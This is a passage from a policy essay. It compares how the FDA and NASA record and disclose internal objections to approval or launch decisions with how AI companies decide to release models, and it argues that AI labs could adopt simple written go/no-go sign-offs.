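These agencies differ from AI companies in ways that favour disclosure. They are public bodies and are legally required to explain many of their decisions. The FDA was also judging another organization's product, so its reviewers had no sales to lose, whereas an AI company decides whether to launch its own product.

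Civil servants also have better protection when they object. Unger challenged his superior's superior and was still arguing with the commissioner two months later. An AI employee who did the same might reasonably think of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, whatever the true reason. A written objection could also help people harmed by a model sue its developer, whereas US law largely shields federal agencies from damages claims over judgements like these.

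Slowness is another obstacle. Califf's ruling came 60 days after Unger's appeal, longer than Anthropic's six-week delay of its latest model. An AI company would need something closer to NASA's review, which took two days and ended with officials signing a form. If every senior person had to sign "go" or "no-go" before a launch, with room for a sentence of explanation, the extra work would take minutes.

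Commercial secrecy is a weaker excuse for recording nothing. O'Connor and Scolese explained their votes in writing without revealing any design that a rival could use, and safety staff at an AI company could do the same.

Disclosure that depends on goodwill can also stop with little notice. MacGregor and colleagues noted in 2020 that the FDA was replacing separate reviews by each discipline with a single integrated one, and questioned whether it would keep publishing internal disagreements. The FDA later began publishing many of the letters in which it refuses to approve a drug, which would help fill the gap left by counting only approved drugs. In November 2026 it appeared to have paused those disclosures, according to Liu (2026) in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.
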